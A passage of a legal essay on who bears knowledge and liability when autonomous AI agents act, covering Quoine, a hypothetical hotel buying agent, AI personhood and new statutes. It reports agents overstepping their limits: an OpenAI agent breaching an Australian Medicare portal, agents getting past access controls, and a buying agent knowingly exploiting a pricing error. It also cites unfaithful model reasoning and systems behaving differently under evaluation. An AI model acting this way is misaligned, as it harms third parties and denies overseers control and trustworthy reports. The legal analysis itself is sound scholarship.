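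### Harm that nobody asked for

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that the government was not told until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

Under the Ninth Circuit's approach, a court would first ask whose machine contacted the portal. If it was OpenAI's, no user's browser stood in between, and OpenAI would be the obvious candidate for having made the entry. If the agent was running on a customer's computer, the approach would point to the customer, even if she had not asked for anything like it. That would be a strange result, because the user in *Amazon v Perplexity* had directed the Assistant to the site it visited, and the judges' reasoning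 seems much less persuasive without that fact.

Wu's test does not help much either. A developer can inherit only the permission its user has. An Amazon customer can let the developer's agent use their account, but a user with no right to enter a government portal has no permission to pass on. The test would show that the entry was unauthorised, but not who was to blame for it.

In criminal law, at least, blame depends on what somebody knew. Section 478.1 of Australia's Criminal Code makes it an offence to cause unauthorised access to restricted data if the person intends to cause the access and knows it is unauthorised. Causation is easier to prove than intent or knowledge, because the person's conduct need only have substantially contributed to the access. Someone who started the agent, or gave it an open internet connection, might meet that test. But a person who set the agent some other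 task and learned about the access afterwards neither intended it nor knew it was unauthorised.

A prosecutor could instead try to prove the company's own state of mind. The Code allows a corporation's fault to be proved by showing that its culture encouraged, tolerated or led to the offence. This would matter if staff had seen earlier agents get past access controls and treated it as a sign of persistence. General knowledge that agents sometimes misbehave would be a much weaker basis, as it was for the claim that OpenAI was reckless about ChatGPT's fabrications. As with complaints about a chatbot's false statements, knowledge of the June breach would count against the company mainly if a similar agent later did the same thing.

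In a civil claim for negligence, a court would not need to find knowledge. It would ask what precautions a reasonable developer or user would have taken, such as limiting the sites an agent can reach, requiring approval before it uses a login, or monitoring what it does. Hawthorne, a practising lawyer, warns in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* that reasonable care may not eliminate the risk that agents harm third parties. If so, the portal's owner could bear the loss, like the victim in the Law Commission's example of the household robot. The owner would also face the same practical problem as in the shopping cases, because its own logs would show that something had entered, but the company it wanted to sue would probably hold the instructions and the record of the agent's intermediate steps.

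## What happens to these rules when no programmer wrote the behaviour?

In *Quoine*, the trial judge, Simon Thorley, confined the programmer test to deterministic programs. B2C2's program did only what its programmer had told it to do, and he thought a trial judge should develop unsettled law only as far as the case required. He wrote in his 2019 judgment in the Singapore International Commercial Court that the law would develop further, particularly where a computer could be said to have "a mind of its own". He also quoted Lord Briggs of the UK Supreme Court, who had imagined a factory staffed entirely by robots when deciding a patent case, *Warner-Lambert v Generics* (2018). If the patent covered manufacture only for a particular purpose, a court would still have to identify the purpose of the manufacture. Lord Briggs wrote that judges can already identify the governing mind of a corporation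 and "will no doubt be able to do the same for robots".

Machine-learning systems now buy, sell and negotiate for companies, and no court appears to have decided whose knowledge counts when a company profits from someone's mistake through such a system.

### Why the programmer test fails

The Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) could apply the programmer test because Boonen had written the instruction that produced the strange offer and could explain why he wrote it.

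Nobody could give that kind of explanation for a learned system. Training adjusts a very large number of numerical settings until the system's outputs score well against examples or rewards. Engineers choose the examples and rewards, but not the settings that make the system accept one price and refuse another.

The people involved also tend to work for different companies. Boonen was both B2C2's co-founder and its programmer, so his knowledge was easy to treat as the company's. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a typical AI supply chain as made up of data providers, model developers, application developers and users, none of whom can see all of it. An engineer at the model developer may never have heard of the company whose contract is in dispute.

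Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can lead to a purchase on one run and a refusal on the next. A court might learn that a system accepts a certain offer in 83 runs out of 100, which is useful evidence about the system but does not reveal anybody's purpose.

Part of the test still applies, because companies give their AI agents written instructions. If a manager wrote "buy at once when a price looks like a typing error", that instruction would show that the manager knew of that type of mistake and meant to profit from it, as the *Quoine* majority required. SCL's *Explainable machine learning*, an article for technology lawyers, doubts that courts should look to the programmer's knowledge when machine learning made the decision. That doubt is strongest when every written instruction was innocent.

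### One order under four rules

Suppose a hotel group uses an AI agent, developed by a software company, to buy supplies. The group has told the agent to keep the rooms equipped at the lowest cost. A wholesaler's employee lists a £400 television at £4 by mistake. The agent writes in its log that similar models cost between £380 and £420 and that this price looks wrong, then orders 1,000 of them, paying £4,000 for goods worth £400,000. Nobody at the hotel group sees the log or the order until the televisions arrive, and the wholesaler wants them back.

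A wrong price is a mistake about a term of the contract, so the difficulty that defeated the common law argument in *Quoine* does not arise. The £396,000 therefore depends only on whether the hotel group knew of the mistake.

| Whose knowledge counts | Result in Singapore law | What the rule rewards |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's | The sale stands | Using an agent that someone else built |
| The deployer's staff's | The sale stands | Leaving the agent unsupervised |
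| Lord Mance's reasonable trader's | The wholesaler can cancel | Sellers who do not check their prices |
| The deployer's, including what is in the log | The sale is void | Agents that write little down |

The software company's engineers knew that a buying agent would sometimes come across a mispriced product. They did not build it to exploit such errors, so they would not meet the majority's test. The rule would also work badly if one of them had trained the agent to hunt for typing errors, because the hotel group would lose its bargain over a plan it knew nothing about. A developer would have to test its agent on mispriced listings to find out how often it buys them.

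No employee of the hotel group knew of the order. A rival chain that makes a manager approve every purchase above £2,000 would lose the same bargain, because the manager would see a £4 television and realise the price was a mistake. The rule therefore leaves the less careful company better off. The *Quoine* majority limited this effect by also counting what the person running a program learns before the contract forms. If the hotel group's purchasing manager had discovered in March that the agent was taking advantage of other sellers' typing errors, and had left it running so that it would find more, that knowledge would probably count against the group in June.

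Constructive knowledge would help the wholesaler more. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), a paper proposing a public register of AI agents, argues that because incidents of agents exceeding their instructions have been published, deployers ought to know that such harm can happen. It treats an agent's unpredictability as part of the foreseeable risk and says this cannot excuse the company that deployed it. But the argument concerns negligence and directors' duties. Under Singapore's law of mistake, the wholesaler would have to prove unconscionable conduct as well as constructive knowledge, and under *Digilandmall* whether conduct is unconscionable depends on what the buyer actually knew.

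Lord Mance would ask whether anyone who knew the market could have seen a £4 price for a television as anything but a gross error. His test suits a learned system better than the majority's because it does not require a judge to find out how the software works. He wrote that the law must adapt to "algorithmic programmes and artificial intelligence", and his reasoning does not depend on the program being deterministic. Under this test the hotel group loses nothing it had bargained for, but the test protects a wholesaler that could have checked its own price list. It also gives little help when the price is £280, which might be a sale price. An English court would find it harder than a Singaporean one to adopt the test, since the *Quoine* majority read the English cases as suggesting, on balance, that equity gives no relief for unilateral mistake.

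**The log as the deployer's knowledge.** If a human buyer had written the same note, the hotel group would almost certainly count as knowing what its employee knew, and the sale would be void. It seems odd that the hotel group should gain £396,000 by using software instead. But a program is not an agent in law, so a court would have to create a new rule to treat the log as the hotel group's knowledge. Such a rule would favour companies whose software keeps brief records. It would also make the sale void rather than voidable, so an innocent dealer who had bought 600 of the televisions from the hotel group might have to give them up.

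### What a log can prove

The note in the hotel group's log is good evidence that the system had processed the comparison prices and classified the offer as an error before it ordered, but much weaker evidence of why it ordered. The classification may have played no part, or it may have been the whole reason.

Whether a programmer wrote the behaviour hardly matters in the law of mistake, because a buyer who knows the price is wrong cannot enforce the sale whatever his motive. It matters much more where a court must find a purpose, as in a spoofing case. A prosecutor there would rely on the model's written reasoning, and in the Anthropic research Hoffman cites, such reasoning left out about three-quarters of the hints that had changed a model's answer.

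That figure also limits what a court can infer from a log with no such note. If the same rate applied to suspicions about prices, about 25 of every 100 orders influenced by a suspected error would have a note in the log, and a rule that depended on notes would miss the other 75. The research tested an older model on planted hints, not a buying agent on price lists, so the real rate could be quite different. Hoffman warns that later models may not disclose more of their reasoning, since commercial and training pressures can push it out of the visible record.

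A note may also mean less than it appears to. Suppose the agent wrote "price looks wrong" on 300 orders last year, and 285 of them turned out to be clearance sales, so the phrase was right one time in twenty. In *Digilandmall* the court said it can find actual knowledge if a party was *probably* aware of the error. A warning with that record would not meet the standard, but it would if 270 of the 300 orders had been real errors. The hotel group could produce these figures from its own records, and a judge could learn more from them than from asking the agent what it had meant.

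Hoffman asks whether a model's reasoning is more like a witness's testimony, a party's admission or something stranger. Testimony and admissions both assume that somebody is reporting a belief they once held. The hotel group's note avoids part of this problem because the agent generated it before the order. An explanation that the agent generates after the wholesaler complains deserves very little weight. Hoffman's draft contract clause would still admit agents' reasoning to prove fraud.

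Courts can rely on logs only if someone keeps them. At a US Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems, recommended preserving agents' *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes before it acts, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). If courts treated every log as its owner's knowledge, companies would have a reason to keep as little as possible. The rule would therefore need a duty to preserve records and an adverse inference against companies that deleted them.

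### Judging the conduct instead of the mind

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that AI programs have no intentions in the human sense, so a rule that depends on intent may give immunity to anyone who acts through such a program. They would hold the programs to objective standards, either by presuming that an actor intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions or by requiring reasonable care. The people and companies that design, deploy and use the programs would have to meet those standards and would be liable if they did not.

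Ayres and Balkin's main example is defamation. American law requires actual malice so that fear of lawsuits does not stop people from discussing public issues. A program has no such fear, so Ayres and Balkin would apply an objective standard and treat a false AI statement like an injury from a badly designed product. But the program's developer can fear lawsuits. A company facing thousands of claims might block every question about a politician, and the public would lose true answers along with the false ones. The objective standard would also have changed the reasoning in *Walters* more than the result. The plaintiff did not rebut the evidence that OpenAI led the industry in preventing errors, and a company that takes reasonable care would meet an objective standard too.

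In the television example, a court applying an objective standard would ask what a reasonable buyer would have concluded from the information the agent had. A reasonable buyer would easily recognise £4 as a mistake. If the wholesaler had typed £340 instead of £400, a human buyer would see an ordinary discount, but an agent that had read three years of the wholesaler's invoices might find that the wholesaler had never sold below £395. The hotel group could keep the discount under a human standard, but a standard based on what a competent agent could work out would require it to question far more of the good prices it was offered, and it could safely accept fewer bargains as agents became more capable.

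Criminal law is a worse fit. English courts once convicted people of reckless damage for failing to notice an obvious risk. In *R v G* (2003), where two boys aged 11 and 12 had set fire to newspapers behind a shop, the House of Lords abandoned that test because it punished people who had not realised the risk. A legislature could make an exception for companies that use AI, but the defendant might still be an ordinary user.

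### Reading the design

Mukherjee and Chang keep the requirement of a mental element and look for evidence of it in a system's goals, predictions and safety features. They call this approach *Operational Agency*. Their *Operational Agency Graph* is a diagram of how the developer, any company that adapted the model, the deployer, the user and the AI systems affected one another. A court would use the graph to divide the blame. Mukherjee and Chang apply it to five kinds of case, including self-driving car collisions and algorithmic price-fixing.

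For the televisions, the graph would show a software company that supplied no check for abnormal prices, a hotel group that asked for the lowest cost and required no approval, and an agent that classified the price as wrong and ordered anyway. The missing checks are sound evidence about the people involved, because somebody decided to launch without them. The agent's prediction, however, shows what the system calculated that night, and no one at either company had made that calculation. A court that treated the prediction as their foresight would in effect be imposing the log rule, and should defend that rule openly.

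Chiappetta and Mahari propose measuring how far a system behaves like an intentional actor. Evaluators score it from 0 to 4 on purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time, and coherence, and the average places it on one of five levels. An average of 3.0 puts a system on the second-highest level and 3.6 on the highest. In their example, a contract-drafting system scores about 3.0, and they think it should need a lawyer's approval for important clauses.

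Suppose the buying agent scored 3 for purpose, 3 for foresight, 2 for volition, 2 for commitment and 3 for coherence. Its average would be 2.6, which is on the middle level. If evaluators raised its foresight to 4 because it is very good at spotting pricing errors, the average would rise only to 2.8 and the level would stay the same. The ability that matters most to the wholesaler therefore barely affects the result. That is acceptable for the score's intended use, which is to decide how much supervision a system needs. In court, the score would bear mainly on negligence, since a company that ran a high-scoring agent without supervision would have to explain why. Chiappetta and Mahari also acknowledge that a system might behave differently under evaluation than in use.

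### An AI agent with money of its own

A more radical proposal would make the AI agent a legal person with its own assets. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, argues that agents are already becoming subjects of law in practice, whatever their formal status. He describes a founder who hands a start-up's market research, product design and investor forecasts to three agents and does not supervise them. If the forecasts are false, an agent has done something that would be fraud if a human did it, but the agent cannot be a defendant, and it is hard to hold the founder vicariously liable.

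Mukherjee and Chang, who oppose personhood for AI, describe an old precedent for something short of it. A Roman slave was not a legal person but could trade with a fund called a *peculium*. If the slave had acted on the master's orders, the master was liable in full. Otherwise creditors could recover only up to the value of the fund. A modern version might require the hotel group to set aside £50,000 for its agent. That would be enough for most disputes over supplies, but if the agent broke into a competitor's computers and caused £2 million of damage, the victim would bear £1.95 million of it. A legislature could require more money or insurance, but an insurer would base its premium on how carefully the company had built or supervised the agent, which negligence courts already examine.

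Giving software legal personality would not settle the question of knowledge either. Companies have been legal persons for centuries, and courts still look for a human being who knew or intended something on the company's behalf. Parliament could provide that an AI person knows whatever its log contains, but it could just as easily provide that the hotel group knows it, without making the AI a person. If the hotel group runs 200 copies of the same agent, a court would also have to decide whether they are one person with one fund or 200 persons with separate funds, and whether a copy in Leeds knows what a copy in Bristol has read.

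### Liability whatever anyone knew

Strict liability would make the developer or deployer pay for whatever harm an AI agent caused. It differs from negligence mainly in who bears the harm that remains after every sensible precaution. Suppose a deployer spends £50,000 a year on safeguards that prevent £200,000 of damage, and £30,000 of damage still happens. Under negligence the victims bear that £30,000, whereas under strict liability the deployer does, and must then consider whether the agent is worth running at all.

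Blycha and colleagues regard strict liability for deployers as an open question. They warn that the exposure could be large enough to deter companies from using agents unless there are ways to manage and insure it. They also think courts would struggle to trace an agent's acts to the person who should pay, and strict liability does not solve that problem. At the Senate hearing, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged Congress to impose strict liability on developers instead. A developer can fix a fault for every customer at once, but a deployer decides whether to use the agent on a hospital's network. Holding only one of them liable would leave the other with less reason to be careful.

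Strict liability suits collisions and break-ins, where somebody has to pay for damage. It does not fit rules that use a person's state of mind to separate lawful from unlawful conduct. Without intent, what would be spoofing is only the cancelling of an order, and a bargain price alone does not make a sale defective. Strict liability also faces a constitutional obstacle in American defamation law, because the Supreme Court held in *Gertz v Robert Welch* (1974) that states may not impose liability without fault for false statements in the press about private individuals.

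### What legislators have changed

Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, people who build, adapt or use an AI system cannot defend themselves by blaming the system for the harm (PYMNTS, *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?*, 2026). The statute, section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, still lets defendants raise other defences and produce evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. It removes a defence but creates no liability, so a claimant who has to prove knowledge must still do so. The statute would not have helped Walters, because OpenAI answered the actual malice claim by arguing that nobody there knew the statement was false, not that ChatGPT had acted alone.

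Kolt points out that two other American statutes on the most capable models, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act, refer to conduct that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it. This wording lets lawmakers describe a danger without deciding whether a machine can intend anything. It does not avoid the question entirely, though, because whether a killing is murder or an accident depends partly on the killer's state of mind.

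#### The United Kingdom

Parliament has not legislated on the point. The Law Commission's 2025 discussion paper identified gaps in rules that require knowledge or recklessness, but it proposed no reforms. The most detailed British text since then is a legal statement on liability for AI harms, which the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published on 7 July 2026, according to Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). The Taskforce is a government-backed group of lawyers chaired by Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of England's most senior judges. Its statement is not law, but English judges have adopted earlier ones, as Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports, and the *Quoine* appeal judges referred to one on cryptocurrency.

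The drafters concluded that existing English law can cope. According to Enyo Law's summary, the developer or deployer of a system that causes harm by acting autonomously would be liable unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. That depends on what the system can do, how autonomous it is, and how closely somebody supervised it or should have. Nobody can be vicariously liable for the AI itself. A developer whose general-purpose model causes harm through an unforeseeable use further down the supply chain is less likely to be liable than a careless user. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the final version covers *non-delegable duties*, which a person cannot discharge by giving the work to somebody else, in more detail than the draft. A hospital that owes its patients such a duty might be liable for an AI system's error even if a patient could not show which supplier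 had been careless.

Where a claim requires a mental element, a person must still have it. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* covers only harm that nobody caused deliberately. According to the statement, a developer or user would be liable in deceit only if they intended the false output or were reckless about whether it was true, and also intended someone to believe it. A company whose chatbot gives investors false information without any employee knowing would therefore not be liable in deceit, though it might still be liable in negligence.

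#### The European Union

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the product's ability to keep learning after it goes on sale, so a manufacturer cannot answer simply that the system taught itself the dangerous behaviour. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and they presume a defect if it refuses.

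Under English law, strict product liability covers AI only when it is part of a physical product, according to Enyo Law. The infant hurt by the Law Commission's household robot might therefore win under English or EU law without proving carelessness, although under both the manufacturer may have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge then available. A person harmed by software alone has a better claim in the EU. But the Directive compensates individuals for death, injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data, so it would not cover the wholesaler, a business with a purely financial loss, or someone whose reputation a chatbot has damaged.

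The European Commission meant to cover more of these cases with an AI Liability Directive, which it proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025 when it saw no prospect of agreement. The proposal would have helped claimants get evidence about high-risk systems, and in some cases courts would have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. Claimants would still have had to show the fault itself, and the proposal had no rule for whose knowledge counts when no human had any.

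#### The US Senate

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have introduced a bill that would make the operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Before introducing it, Hawley said that developers would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment, and that the bill would make clear that hacking penalties apply to companies and users who deploy an agent to commit crimes. Ohm told Hawley's committee that the need to prove intent under existing hacking laws, a standard written for human offenders, could limit their reach.

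Other senators were working on prevention. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes talks about letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to avoid harm. The draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Depending on its final wording, it might displace AB 316 without providing another rule on attribution. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that on 7 October the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published her own framework for catastrophic risks. The same day, Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Nicholas Wu's *Democrat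 rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). None of these proposals appears to have become law, and any bill that Congress has not passed lapses when its term ends in early January 2027.

California's government is meanwhile testing what existing law can do. Blycha and colleagues report that on 16 November it sued OpenAI over several alleged cyberattacks by the company's agents. The state alleges that OpenAI *knowingly* developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and misled the public about safety. The first allegation concerns what OpenAI knew about its safeguards, not whether it knew of any particular break-in.

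Hawley's plan takes the same approach to recklessness. If reckless design were enough, a prosecutor could rely on a test report from months earlier that showed agents getting past access controls, and on the meeting where someone decided to release the product anyway. The prosecutor would still have to show that a person whose state of mind counts as the company's had read the report.
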